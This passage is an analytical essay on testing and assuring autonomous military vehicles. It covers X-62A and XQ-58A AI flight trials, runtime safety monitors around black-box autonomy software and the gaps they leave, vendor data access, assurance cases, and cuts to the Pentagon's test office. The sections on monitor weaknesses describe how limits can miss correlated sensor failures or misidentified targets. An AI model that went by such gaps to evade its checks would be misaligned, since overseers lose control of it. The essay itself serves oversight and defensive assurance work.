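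The trips also let the software change very quickly. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that the joint team made 12 AI flights in the first half of December 2022. Engineers could swap agents in minutes, or revise one after a flight and fly it again within hours. By September 2023 the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). That is nearly 5,000 lines per flight, so the flights provide very little evidence about any one version. They are better evidence about the safety trips, which stayed the same throughout.

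That September, the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, fast enough to cover that distance in just over a second. The safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights, which is encouraging but doesn't show how often the automatic trips disengaged it. The number of trips per flight hour would better measure how the agents behaved, but the official accounts don't include it.

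Later tests went beyond dogfights. In 2025 students at the school tested agents that dodge simulated missiles. To turn left, one agent banked right and pushed the nose down, which left the crew floating out of their seats, a crew member told Aerospace America. For years the X-62A's agents had worked without real sensors. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists this gap alongside contested environments and uncooperative opponents. In April 2026 an agent used live infrared data to intercept a real aircraft 27 times in eight flights, according to AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that a parallel programme tested new safety rules that keep the aircraft within limits its users set.

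The testers on these projects had much closer contact with the developers than the patrol boat's testers do. Johns Hopkins APL, a university laboratory, wrote some of the agents and built the framework that connected every team's agent to the aircraft. It also coordinated changes to the agents, the control laws and the test points before each flight. The students helped Lockheed Martin build the agents for the missile tests. It isn't clear from the public accounts whether anyone on the government side could read every company's code, but the safety trips didn't require that access.

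This contact helped the teams correct the agents' behaviour. The early simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, and the team added one before the live flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Without that rule, an agent could have learned to win with manoeuvres that would break a real F-16. The safety trips would presumably have cut off such an agent repeatedly without revealing why it kept attempting those manoeuvres. In another case, pilots complained that an agent closed in too fast for a gunshot. Engineers at Shield AI, one of the developers, added a limit on closing speed to its training and report that it was more precise and safer in the next tests.

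The X-62A is therefore good evidence that limits make it safe to test unproven software. It is weaker evidence that a navy can send such software to sea without access, because the X-62A's fallback ends with a trained pilot taking the controls, and the patrol boat has nobody aboard.

### Gaps in the limits on an uncrewed jet

The XQ-58A, an uncrewed jet that machine-learned agents first flew in July 2023, is a closer comparison. The U.S. Air Force's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* quotes the colonel in charge of AI testing as saying the flight "proved out a multi-layer safety framework". Bowers and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, call the framework "effective but imperfect". Bowers belonged to the squadron that tests such aircraft, and Thomas works at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

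Before the flight, the squadron used a method for working out what would happen if each command in a system were given, withheld or mistimed. The analysts treated the AI as a black box that could do anything at any time, and checked whether the limits would still work.

They found that the limits would not prevent every likely problem. One layer clipped each of the agent's commands to an allowed range, but it checked them separately, so it could allow two commands that were dangerous together. On the patrol boat, full throttle and full rudder might each be acceptable, but both at once could roll the boat over. The layer also kept no record of earlier commands, so it couldn't stop an agent from swinging the controls back and forth more and more widely.

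Another layer switched the agent off at certain speeds and altitudes, but the team couldn't easily change those thresholds, so testing the cut-off would have meant flying the aircraft right up to its real limits. The remote pilot also had no direct indication of whether the agent was in control. The team could cover such gaps with extra test procedures, but Bowers and Thomas consider these heavy-handed and recommend doing the analysis while engineers can still change the design.

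The analysts could find this without looking inside the neural network, but they needed to know in detail how the limiters, the cut-off and the pilot's display worked. If the patrol boat's vendor also supplies the monitor and keeps its code secret, the navy has the same problem with a smaller program.

### Whether a verified limit makes internals unnecessary

A vendor could reasonably argue that a navy with its own verified monitor does not need to see inside the autonomy software, because the cause of a dangerous order hardly matters if the monitor blocks every such order.

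The argument works well for speed limits, altitude limits and boundaries, because the vehicle can measure its own speed and position with simple instruments and each rule compares two numbers. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested such limits on the X-62A with a human at the controls. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the system kept the aircraft within limits on altitude, g-force and area, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. A pilot doing that is at least as unpredictable as most software. The boat's boundary would be less secure in wartime, though, because an enemy can jam the satellite signals the monitor uses to locate the boat.

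The argument also works for some collisions, and it can save a great deal of testing. Direct trials would need about 300,000 missions without a collision to support a limit of one in 100,000. Suppose instead that the autonomy software gets into danger once in 1,000 missions and the monitor fails to rescue the boat one time in 100. Together they would produce one collision in 100,000 missions. The navy could check the monitor's failure rate with 299 staged emergencies, provided the monitor rescued the boat every time. But multiplying the two rates is valid only if the monitor does as well in the emergencies the software really causes as in the staged ones.

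A program that monitors the vendor's software won't catch its mistakes if both rely on the same sensors. A monitor that takes its list of obstacles from the vendor's perception software will miss every skiff that the software misses. Suppose the navy gives the monitor its own radar, and the vendor's cameras miss one vessel in 100 while the radar misses one in 20. If the misses were unrelated, both would miss one vessel in 2,000. But the cameras mostly miss unlit wooden skiffs, which also return faint radar echoes. If the radar misses half of those the cameras miss, both systems miss about one vessel in 200. Seeing the software's training images would help the navy discover which vessels the cameras miss.

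Bad sensor data can also make the fallback dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues warn that if the F-16's navigation unit failed, the ground-avoidance system could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore checks its inputs and won't act when it detects a fault. If the patrol boat's fallback worked the same way, a radar fault would leave the boat without protection until somebody repaired the radar.

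The argument weakens further where stopping is dangerous. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so its fallback might be to circle in a safe area. If the patrol boat stops, a tanker 300 metres behind it can't stop in time. The 220-metre switching distance guarantees only that the patrol boat will be stationary when the oncoming vessel reaches it, and that vessel may still hit it. Two limits can also conflict, as when the only way to avoid a ferry is to leave the patrol area, so somebody has to decide in advance which limit takes priority.

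Sometimes the safe action is to do nothing. Hobbs and colleagues describe interlocks, which block a recovery manoeuvre in certain conditions, such as when a robot is physically connected to another machine. The drone boat that capsized its towboat in June 2025 was following a rule to stay 80 metres from other objects. An interlock that disabled the rule while the boat was under tow might have prevented the accident.

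A monitor offers the least protection against misidentified targets. If the boat's target recogniser misclassifies a ferry as an attack craft, the boat can fire on it while staying within every limit on speed, distance and area. To block the shot, the monitor would have to classify the vessel correctly, which the recogniser failed to do. No simple rule like the one for stopping distance separates safe shots from unsafe ones.

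Cruder limits still help. The navy could forbid firing outside a marked area, at any vessel with a civilian transponder signal, or without a person's approval. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports that the X-62A team trained and tested its agents to respect weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire. But if a ferry strays into the firing area with a broken transponder, only the recogniser and the person who approves the shot can prevent an attack on it. The navy therefore has more reason to demand the recogniser's training data than that of any other part of the boat.

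### Keeping the monitor separate

The monitor also has to keep running when the autonomy software malfunctions. If both share a processor and the autonomy software occupies the processor for two seconds, the boat travels 30 metres before the monitor can react. The 110-metre switching distance allows for only a one-second delay and a 20-metre error, so the boat could still hit something.

Code isolation limits what unverified software can affect by keeping critical software apart from the rest. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems recommends isolating security-critical code, such as the software that checks who may log in, and building critical and non-critical software on separate platforms. The drawbacks are a higher initial cost and the need for an open, modular design.

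On the patrol boat, the surest way to isolate the monitor is to run it on its own small computer, wired directly to the hull controller. The navy can test this isolation without the vendor's source code by overloading the autonomy computer, or unplugging it while the boat is moving, and timing how long the monitor takes to act.

The guidebook describes runtime assurance as a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomy software and recommends using one even for black-box components. But it warns that the wrapper adds complexity, uses computing power and must itself be verified, and that defining the safe limits is difficult when many quantities interact.

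The monitor's records can make up for some of the missing access. If the monitor logs every order it discards, the navy can see how often the vendor's software issues dangerous orders. If that rate rises from three per 100 missions to 12 after an update, the navy has good reason to return to the old version, even if the monitor prevented every accident.

### Limits in combat

Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, objected in December 2023 to human intervention in air combat, saying "if you try to intervene, you're going to lose". He argued that even the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to react, while a computer needs far less. His argument weighs against relying on a safety pilot in battle. If anything, it favours an automatic monitor, which can react as fast as the software it checks.

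But automatic limits can also cause a vehicle to lose a fight. Singletary and colleagues point out that conservative safety trips may keep a vehicle from achieving its goal, because the best manoeuvres often lie close to the limit. As an aircraft nears a limit, their system gradually mixes a safe manoeuvre into the pilot's commands instead of switching abruptly to a fallback. The rest of the time, it leaves those commands unchanged. The patrol boat's monitor could likewise begin to slow the boat at 250 metres instead of braking hard at 220.

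An enemy who learns the rules can also exploit them. If the patrol boat stops for anything that comes straight at it, an attacker can halt it with a cheap speedboat and fire on it while it sits still.

One option is to make the limits adjustable. The F-16's ground-avoidance system has a normal setting, a setting with smaller margins for low flying, and an off switch, and these choices made pilots more willing to trust it. The navy could give the patrol boat a wartime setting, but at full speed the guarantee is lost if the switching distance for a stationary obstacle is less than 110 metres. If a commander cuts the distance to 60 metres, the boat will still be moving at about 9.5 metres per second when it reaches the obstacle, even if the radar reading is exactly right. That risk may be sensible when the obstacle is probably a decoy, but it would be reckless among anchored skiffs. The navy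 should therefore decide before a war who may change the setting and where.

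## Buying evidence: access terms, assurance cases and outside assessors

A navy that wants to see the recogniser's training data should ask for it before choosing a vendor. Suppose three companies bid to supply the patrol boat's software, and letting navy testers examine the training images and trial logs would cost each company about $2 million in staff time and legal work. A bidder that charges $10 million for this access may lose the contract to one that charges $3 million. Two years later, the navy has 30 boats running the winner's software, crews trained on its screens and a repair depot equipped for it. Changing vendors would now cost $50 million, so the winner can charge $30 million for the same access.

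### Why access costs more after selection

Economists call this a hold-up problem. Goertner and Lucyshyn (2025), in *Time Value of Data Decision Modeling for Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, trace it to two conditions. Someone has to invest in things that have little value outside the deal, and the parties can't specify in advance exactly what they will need. The navy's depot is worth little with another company's software, and when the navy signed the contract, it didn't know it would later want to count pictures of anchored skiffs.

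This can happen without anyone behaving badly. IDA, a research institute that advises the Pentagon, points out that companies may compete only for the development contract, many years before the buyer negotiates the price of later batches with the sole remaining supplier. MITRE's *Gaining Leverage over Vendor Lock* warns that a programme which gives up its chance to obtain data rights before award may face an "exorbitant price" for them decades later, if the supplier will sell them at all.

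The vendor also knows how many of its night trials went badly, while the navy knows only what the vendor's summary reports. Competition helps here too, because if two bidders offer their complete trial logs and a third offers only a summary, the navy has some reason to worry about the third. A refusal doesn't prove that the trials went badly, since a small company may refuse because it can't afford the lawyers.

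American buyers have often missed this moment. *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, examined five weapon programmes, including the F-35 fighter and the Virginia-class submarine. The programmes had come to rely on single suppliers because they lacked data rights, and they had few remedies once the equipment was in service. In 2014 GAO had recommended that the Pentagon write an intellectual property strategy for the F-35, and the programme released one in July 2025. These programmes needed data for repairs, and testers' needs are easier to overlook because repairs cost money every year and have powerful advocates.

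### Asking while there is still competition

The simplest protection is to write test access into the solicitation, the document that invites companies to bid. Pentagon solicitations can include a list of all the data the vendor must deliver, and Burr reports that the department's November 2025 manual tells officials to prepare this list early. For the patrol boat, testers might ask for an input that accepts recorded sensor data, a log of every object the software detects, notice of each retraining, and 20 days a year with the vendor's engineers. These terms are better than a promise of "reasonable access", because the two sides will disagree about what is reasonable as soon as something goes wrong.

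Asking for everything is also a mistake. GAO notes that excessive demands can raise the price or keep companies from bidding. The programmes it examined received thousands of data items and struggled to check whether they were complete and accurate. A navy with only three qualified engineers also gains little from five years of logs if it doesn't know which nights to examine first.

US law also bars the Pentagon from requiring a company to give up certain rights in technical data as a condition of winning a contract (U.S. Code, 2011). Blank Rome's *DOD's Extraction of Data Rights in Competitive Procurements* explains that the Pentagon can't insist on more rights than it would already be entitled to, which depends on who paid for development. Bidders who think a solicitation demands too much can challenge it, which could delay the purchase. Requiring a data input or a detection log is probably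 safer, because it specifies a feature of the product and doesn't take away any of the vendor's rights.

A buyer can also reward bidders for offering more. The US Army did this around 2014 in its competition for the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, an armoured truck. The Atlantic Council's *Better Buying Power at Work* describes the draft rules. Each bidder could offer a technical data package, detailed enough for another company to build the truck, at a separate price. When comparing bids, the Army would subtract this amount from the bidder's total:

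(the most the Army would pay for the package − the bidder's price for it) × a multiplier for the value of future competition

If a navy used the same formula for test access, with a ceiling of $10 million and a multiplier of 1.5, a bidder who offered access for $4 million would have $9 million taken off its bid when bids were compared. In his article, James Hasík approves of the scheme but calls the multiplier "effectively a fudge factor", because nobody can know what future competition will be worth. The Army obtained the truck's data package, and in 2023 it awarded the next production contract to AM General instead of the original maker, Oshkosh. A data package for building trucks is different from access for testing software, but the case shows that a buyer can make companies compete on the price of their information.

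If the navy doesn't yet know what evidence it will need, it can buy a priced option, which is a right to buy something later at a price fixed now. It might pay $500,000 for the right to examine the training data and source code for $4 million at any time in the next five years. Testers get nothing at first, but if operators suddenly have to take over from the software twice as often as before, the navy can exercise the option without bargaining. The contract has to say that the option covers the version in service when the navy exercises it, or the navy may pay $4 million to inspect a model that left service two years earlier.

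Goertner and Lucyshyn could not find any major US weapon programme that had made much use of such options for component parts. They think the main obstacle is setting a price, because no open market shows what the data are worth. They studied hardware, and pricing may be even harder for a model that changes every fortnight. They also discuss a subscription, in which the buyer pays for access as needed and the vendor has a reason to keep the data up to date.

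### What access is worth

Testers can estimate the most they should pay for access. Suppose each sea trial costs $20,000 in crew time, fuel and range fees. The 2,995 failure-free missions needed to support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 missions would then cost about $60 million. If access justifies running 2,000 fewer trials, it is worth up to $40 million to the navy. If it justifies only 1,000 fewer, it is worth up to $20 million. If access costs $4 million, plus $1 million for engineers to examine the material, it pays for itself once it replaces 250 trials.

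Freeman and Wach propose comparing the two costs this way, but they haven't tested how many trials access saves. The navy would have to choose the figure of 2,000 itself, and the vendor would have an incentive to argue for a high one.

The calculation also assumes that the navy would otherwise have run all 2,995 trials. A navy that planned 30 was only going to spend $600,000, so access can't save it $40 million. Access is valuable to that navy because it could reveal faults that 30 trials would miss. If a fault causes 30 failures a year across the fleet and each costs $500,000 on average, the fault costs $15 million a year. If the navy thinks there is a one-in-five chance that such a fault exists and that its testers would find it only with access, access is worth about $3 million in the first year.

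The navy shouldn't promise the vendor a shorter test in return for opening its files, because those files can also give testers reasons to ask for more trials.

### Payment by results and warranties

A contract can also give the vendor a financial reason to find faults itself. Suppose the navy holds back $1 million until the boat completes 30 missions without a failure. Cutting the boat's failure rate from one mission in 100 to one in 1,000 would raise its chance of passing from 74 to 97 percent. The vendor's expected payment would rise by only about $230,000, which may be less than the work costs. With a 300-mission test, the gain would be about $690,000.

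Payments tied to test results also encourage the vendor to prepare for the test and to dispute failures. The navy should keep some runs secret and decide in advance who rules on disputed runs. It can also pay for evidence, for example by releasing a tenth of the price when the vendor delivers its complete logs, whatever the results.

Under a warranty, the vendor pays for failures after delivery, so the price it asks can indicate how reliable it believes its product is. If a boat sails 100 missions a year and each failure costs $50,000 to fix, a vendor whose boat fails once in 100 missions expects to pay $50,000 a year, while a vendor whose boat fails once in 1,000 expects to pay $5,000. The second vendor can make money on a warranty priced at $10,000 a year, but the first would lose $40,000 a year on every boat at that price.

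A warranty may exclude combat, rough handling and any boat whose hull the navy has altered, so the navy and the supplier could dispute many claims. A young company may also go bankrupt after its first serious accident and be unable to honor its warranty. In the 1980s, the US Congress made warranties compulsory for major weapons. GAO estimated in 1996 that the armed services got back about $1 for every $19 they spent on warranties, and Congress repealed the requirement the next year.

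### Inspection, escrow, assessors and ownership

Inspection on the vendor's premises works better if the testers choose what to see. Suppose the vendor has logs of 2,000 night runs, and its summary misreports one in 20 of them. In a week, testers can check 60 logs picked at random from a complete, numbered list, which gives them a 95 percent chance of catching at least one misreported run. If the vendor picks the logs, the inspection provides very little evidence. The contract should also let the testers return after each major update and bring their own test images.

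With escrow, the vendor deposits its code with a third party, which releases it to the buyer if specified events occur. Goertner and Lucyshyn report that Amazon and Walmart use escrow in case a supplier goes out of business, drops a product or fails to perform. It would protect the navy from having 30 boats that nobody can repair. It doesn't help testers while the vendor is healthy, unless the contract adds another trigger, such as a collision that the vendor can't explain within 60 days. The deposit may also be out of date or incomplete, so the escrow agent can rebuild the program from each deposit and compare it with the version on the boats. For a learned model, the deposit has to include the training images and tools, or the navy will be able to run the model but not retrain it.

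A confidential outside assessor examines the software's internals and reports its findings to the navy without passing on the code or the data. An assessor might report that the training set has 212 pictures of vessels at anchor after dark, 190 of them from one harbour. That finding would be nearly as useful to a tester as the pictures themselves, but of little use to a rival company. A one-page certificate that the software "meets good practice" would be almost useless to a tester.

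An assessor that the vendor selects and pays will want to be hired again, so the navy should appoint the assessor, set the questions and receive the full report. It should do this early, while the vendor can still collect more harbour pictures. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), which tested a framework for outside assessments, suggests that such assessments may be most valuable early in a system's life when resources are limited. If the product is already finished, the next best time is before selection, when the vendor can still lose the contract over a bad report.

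There may not be enough assessors. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) recommends that Britain develop a market of trusted ones. An assessor could have examined the training data and development records of Anthropic's Claude for the Pentagon, which evaluated each version before using it but lacked those materials. *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance*, from the technology trade association techUK, therefore overstates the problem when it cites the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a warning and says the US military had "no independent way to evaluate" Claude's behaviour.

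Finally, the navy could pay for new software and own it. Its testers could then read all of it, if the contract required delivery. But the navy would wait years for the software, would need its own engineers to maintain it, and would lose whatever the vendor had learned from steering ferries every day. It could instead own only the parts that testing depends on, such as the simulator, the test datasets and the monitor. The US Air Force has done something similar by owning the A-GRA interface but not the programs on either side of it.

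### An assurance case for the patrol boat

Whatever access the navy obtains, someone has to decide whether the evidence is sufficient. An assurance case presents that evidence in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The Department of Defense recommends assurance cases for autonomous systems.

Suppose the vendor has retrained the perception model on 2,000 new pictures of anchored skiffs. The main claim is that on night patrols, in waves of up to one metre, the boat will pass within 50 metres of an anchored skiff at most once in 1,000 missions. Four smaller claims support it.

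| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software detects anchored skiffs in time | It has learned from many examples and recognises new ones | 2,000 new training pictures; 485 of 500 skiffs detected in the navy's independent test dataset | All the new pictures come from two harbours; 11 of the 15 missed skiffs had no lights |
| The boat avoids what it detects | The planning and steering suit this hull | 120 sea runs, none closer than 60 metres | The fuel tanks were never full |
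| The monitor stops the boat if the software misses a skiff | The monitor has its own radar | 299 staged emergencies, all successful | The obstacle was a steel barge, which returns a strong radar echo |
| The boats run the version that passed these tests | A changed file gives a different checksum | Matching checksums on all 30 boats | Somebody has to check again after each update |

The doubts in the first and third rows both concern unlit wooden skiffs, which the cameras and the radar may both miss. Nobody has tested the monitor in that situation, where the boat most needs it. Each row looks adequate by itself, but by comparing them the navy can find this gap before anyone gets hurt, and it could then repeat some of the staged emergencies with a wooden skiff.

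The first row would look better if the navy had no access to the training pictures. The navy would still have its own score of 485 out of 500, but it wouldn't know about the two harbours, so the table would omit that doubt. A reader should therefore be suspicious of an assurance case that lists few doubts, especially if the vendor wrote it.

The value of an *assurance case* also depends on who reads it. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports on workshops held by an AI certification project, where objective criteria for accepting a case proved hard to set. Ideally, different auditors would reach the same verdict on the same case, but guidelines for writing cases differ, and judging one takes expertise in both safety and data science. Workshop participants also considered splitting a case into modules so that a supplier could keep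 the inner part of its module confidential. The patrol boat's vendor, for example, might show the navy only the claim in the first row. The navy would then have to take the vendor's word for that claim or have an outside assessor read the rest.

### Safety cases in Britain

Britain has made this kind of argument a standard part of defence contracts. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), known as Defence Standard 00-056, requires the contractor to produce a safety case, which is an assurance case about risks to life. The case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" for a given use in a given environment. The contractor must use diverse evidence, so that an error in one piece doesn't undermine the whole argument, and engineering methods that can find counter-evidence (signs that the system isn't safe).

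The safety case draws on what the standard calls the information set, the data that a contractor normally produces while designing and analysing a system. This set must be complete enough for someone to review and repeat all the design and analysis work that affects safety. The ministry may appoint an independent safety auditor, and the contractor must give that auditor "reasonable access" to the information set. If something such as a foreign export control prevents this, the contractor must say so early. The standard mentions nondisclosure agreements as a common way to overcome such obstacles.

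These rules also apply to off-the-shelf products. A vendor that built its software to a different standard has to show that the standard is equivalent and produces equivalent evidence, or supply whatever is missing. A company selling ferry software to the Royal Navy would have to meet these rules even if it had never written a safety case.

But the standard binds a vendor only through its contract, and the two sides can agree to leave out requirements that don't apply. According to the standard, the safety case itself "might not be deliverable", so the ministry may receive only a report summarising the argument, like the forty pages the navy received in the example. Separate guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence says contracts should ensure that the contractor provides its safety data in an auditable form.

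The UK Ministry of Defence's additional directive for AI, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), requires the same confidence in AI from outside suppliers as in AI developed for the ministry. If a supplier's evidence is insufficient, the ministry's own teams may have to produce the rest. The directive also requires a record of where all the training and test data came from. Developers must set aside data for verification, which a separate team uses to check the finished model. Before an existing model is reused, the person responsible for the risk must be satisfied that they have enough information about its assumptions, known errors and weaknesses.

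The directive is less strict about access. It distinguishes what people "must" do from what they "should" do, and says only that contracts "should" consider access to data and algorithms. Its cover note describes the directive as an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools don't exist yet. The directive still tells officials not to adopt AI when gaps in assurance create too much risk.

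Both documents are hard to apply to machine learning. A safety engineer normally traces each requirement through the design to the code that implements it. Defence Standard 00-056 recognises that this may be impossible for a learned model and calls for other arguments instead. The Military Aviation Authority (2025), which regulates British military flying, warns that the resulting risks may be hard to quantify in a safety case. Cockburn and Farrow's 2026 study of how to apply JSP 936 lists eight problem areas, including the adequacy of evidence and argument, according to PulseAugur's summary, *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. More practical help has begun to appear. Whittaker's *AI and Defence* describes a handbook from the ministry's Defence AI Centre with templates for recording a model's purpose, performance and limitations.

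A safety case can also become a formality. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people aboard. BAE Systems had recently prepared the Nimrod's safety case, which Charles Haddon-Cave called "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his official 2009 review. About 40 percent of the hazards were still open when the company presented its work as complete, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved it without reading the reports. The safety case and the outside assessor didn't help the ministry because nobody involved was seriously looking for danger.

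### What the Boeing 737 MAX case shows about access

The 737 MAX is a harder test of whether access rights are enough, because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could already demand any document it wanted before it certified the airliner. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a single faulty sensor caused a program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

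The early version of MCAS could move the horizontal tail by only 0.6 degrees at a time. During development, Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees and also let the program act at low speed. Some FAA test pilots knew about the change, but the engineers responsible for certification didn't, because Boeing hadn't submitted documents describing it. The FAA had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees who acted on the agency's behalf.

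Boeing also had evidence of the danger from a 2012 simulator session, in which one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake and described the result as catastrophic. The safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. A US House committee found in 2020 that Boeing had not told the FAA about this test. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS.

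The FAA's right to see everything did not help the engineers who had no reason to ask about tail movements. They might have learned more by feeding a false sensor reading into a simulator themselves than they did from Boeing's documents. The navy should likewise keep choosing and running its own tests, even when it has access to the vendor's files.

The contract should also require the vendor to disclose problems without being asked. Congress imposed a similar duty in December 2020, when it passed a law requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that move the flight controls without a command from the pilot. The patrol boat's vendor could have to report any change that invalidates an earlier analysis and any test that contradicts its summary. This duty would be harder to meet with learned software. Boeing's engineers knew what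 they had changed in MCAS, which followed a few simple rules, but a vendor that retrains its perception model may not know that the model has become worse at detecting kayaks.

### The vendors' objections and a licence for testing only

Vendors have good reasons to refuse access. A rival who learned which pictures a vendor collected and how it labelled them could save years of work, and anyone with the model file can copy it in minutes. Private investors paid for the software on the assumption that nobody else would have it, and the US statute that limits demands for data rights lists encouraging private development among the government's own interests. Each extra copy is also another target for thieves, and an enemy who obtained one could calculate which paint pattern would hide a boat from the model.

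Giving testers access is particularly burdensome for small firms. A company with 40 employees might need two people working full-time to answer testers' questions. If it decides not to bid, the navy may lose the best product and will have fewer competing bids to use in negotiations. Even a company that can spare the staff has to consider, as Blank Rome's article advises, whether winning one contract makes up for the effect on the rest of its business.

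These objections don't apply equally to everything the navy wants. Logs of night trials reveal little about how the software works, so a vendor has a weak claim that they are trade secrets. The claim is stronger for the training pictures and strongest for the model. The navy can ask for these three things in that order and stop when it has what it needs. It can meet much of the security objection by examining the model on the vendor's computers. If it pays the $2 million that access costs the vendor, a small firm loses mainly its engineers' time.

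A testing-only licence can address many of the remaining concerns while leaving the vendor all its commercial rights. It names the people who may see the material, limits them to evaluating the boat, forbids them to copy the model or build anything from it, and requires them to destroy their notes on the code after an agreed period. It can also permit uses that the default licence doesn't, such as running the program on forty computers at once. An investor has much less to fear from this than from a licence that lets the navy hand the code to a competitor.

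Outside assessors who learn how a vendor solved a problem such as sun glare will remember the solution, whatever the licence says. The vendor could reasonably ask them not to work on rival products for a year, though that makes good assessors harder to find. The navy has to make sure that the confidentiality terms don't cover the findings. If its testers learn that the boat can't detect unlit skiffs, they must be free to tell the crews, accident investigators and any other navy that operates the same boat.

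## Who can refuse a system that has not been adequately tested

Suppose the navy's testers report that the patrol boat can't detect unlit wooden skiffs. The programme manager has promised the fleet 30 boats by June, and the vendor says a repair is coming. The finding protects the people in the skiffs only if somebody has the authority to act on it and keep the boats in harbour, and testers often lack that authority.

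### What makes a tester independent

Testers need a chain of command separate from the programme office, because if their boss has promised to deliver boats by June, they will feel bound by the promise too. People usually call a test organisation independent if it has this separation. But testers also need a budget that the programme manager can't cut, enough expertise to interpret the results without the vendor's help, and access to the data. They must also have the power to approve or block something, and the freedom to publish their findings.

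An organisation with funding and experts can still achieve little if it lacks data or power. Without data, its experts can only repeat the vendor's forty-page summary, and others can ignore even an excellent report if the organisation has no power to make them act on it.

In the United States, three bodies might judge the patrol boat.

| | Programme office | Service's test organisation | Director of Operational Test and Evaluation |
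|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Runs the purchase | Reports to the service's leaders | Reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress |
| Budget | The programme's | The service's, though programmes usually pay for their own tests | Its own, but the Secretary can shrink it |
| Expertise | Knows the product best | Experienced operators and analysts | Specialists, far fewer since 2025 |
| Data | Whatever the contract provides | Mostly what the programme office obtains | A legal right to the Pentagon's own records, but not to the vendor's |
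| Power | Can reject a boat that fails its acceptance test | Can report that the boat isn't ready | Approves test plans and reports before full production, for programmes it oversees |
| Publication | Rare | Rare | An annual report, which by law must have an unclassified version |

The programme office is the least independent of the three but has the strongest power to refuse. It can reject a boat that breaks the contract, but not one that passes a weak acceptance test. The service's testers are more independent of the programme, but they "ultimately answer to the service", as Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center said in Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*, and the service's leaders want equipment quickly.

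The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation comes closest to having a veto. Under US law, the operational test of a major programme can't begin until the director approves the plan in writing. The service can't move beyond the first small production batches until the test is over and the director has reported whether it was adequate and whether the equipment is effective and suitable. But the report doesn't have to be favourable. The official in charge of the purchase can order full production of a boat even if the director finds it unsuitable for use near fishing fleets. The director's influence depends heavily on who else reads the report.

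Germany's parliament has a stronger power in the qualification rule, which is holding up series orders for the HX-2 and Virtus drones. Members of parliament can enforce this rule without understanding target recognition, but it protects soldiers only as well as the qualification tests do.

Who examines a system also depends partly on its price. According to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, the director must oversee programmes above a certain cost and those that officials designate as major, and may add others. Thirty small patrol boats would fall far below a threshold meant for fighters and submarines. Cost is a poor guide to the risk from autonomy software, because one vendor's product could steer boats in six cheap programmes, none large enough to come under the director's oversight.

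### The test office after May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the director's office to drop "non-statutory or redundant functions" and cut its staff, which he expected to save $300 million a year. The order cut the office from 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. By January 2026 the number had risen to 45. These figures come from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Its breakdown by unit adds up to only 89 posts before the cuts, perhaps because it leaves out units that the reorganisation closed. The naval unit, which would handle a patrol boat, fell from 15 posts to six, then rose to eight.

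The office also lost knowledge and standing. Its action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they now had more programmes, some in fields they didn't know. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that they named electronic warfare as a gap. This gap matters for autonomous systems because judging results such as the HX-2's in Lithuania takes a specialist in jamming. The reorganisation also closed a directorate for emerging technologies and removed the senior deputies, who ranked roughly level with a two-star general. More junior officers now do the deputies' work on top of their own.

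Hegseth's order ended contractor support within seven days, including support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which manages the office's test data. For about two months the remaining staff couldn't properly use the data they needed to judge programmes. A budget decision about another organisation can therefore cut testers off from information they have a legal right to.

GAO concluded that the cuts raise the risk of troops receiving weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". Its evidence is largely what the action officers said, and they have an interest in a bigger office. GAO reported no confirmed case of a hidden defect reaching troops, but this kind of harm would be slow to show up in a count of documented defects because the people who used to document them have left.

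Congress has pushed back with a law for fiscal year 2026 that requires the Secretary to request enough money for the director to do the job. In its next budget request, for 2027, the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

### How many programmes the office still oversees

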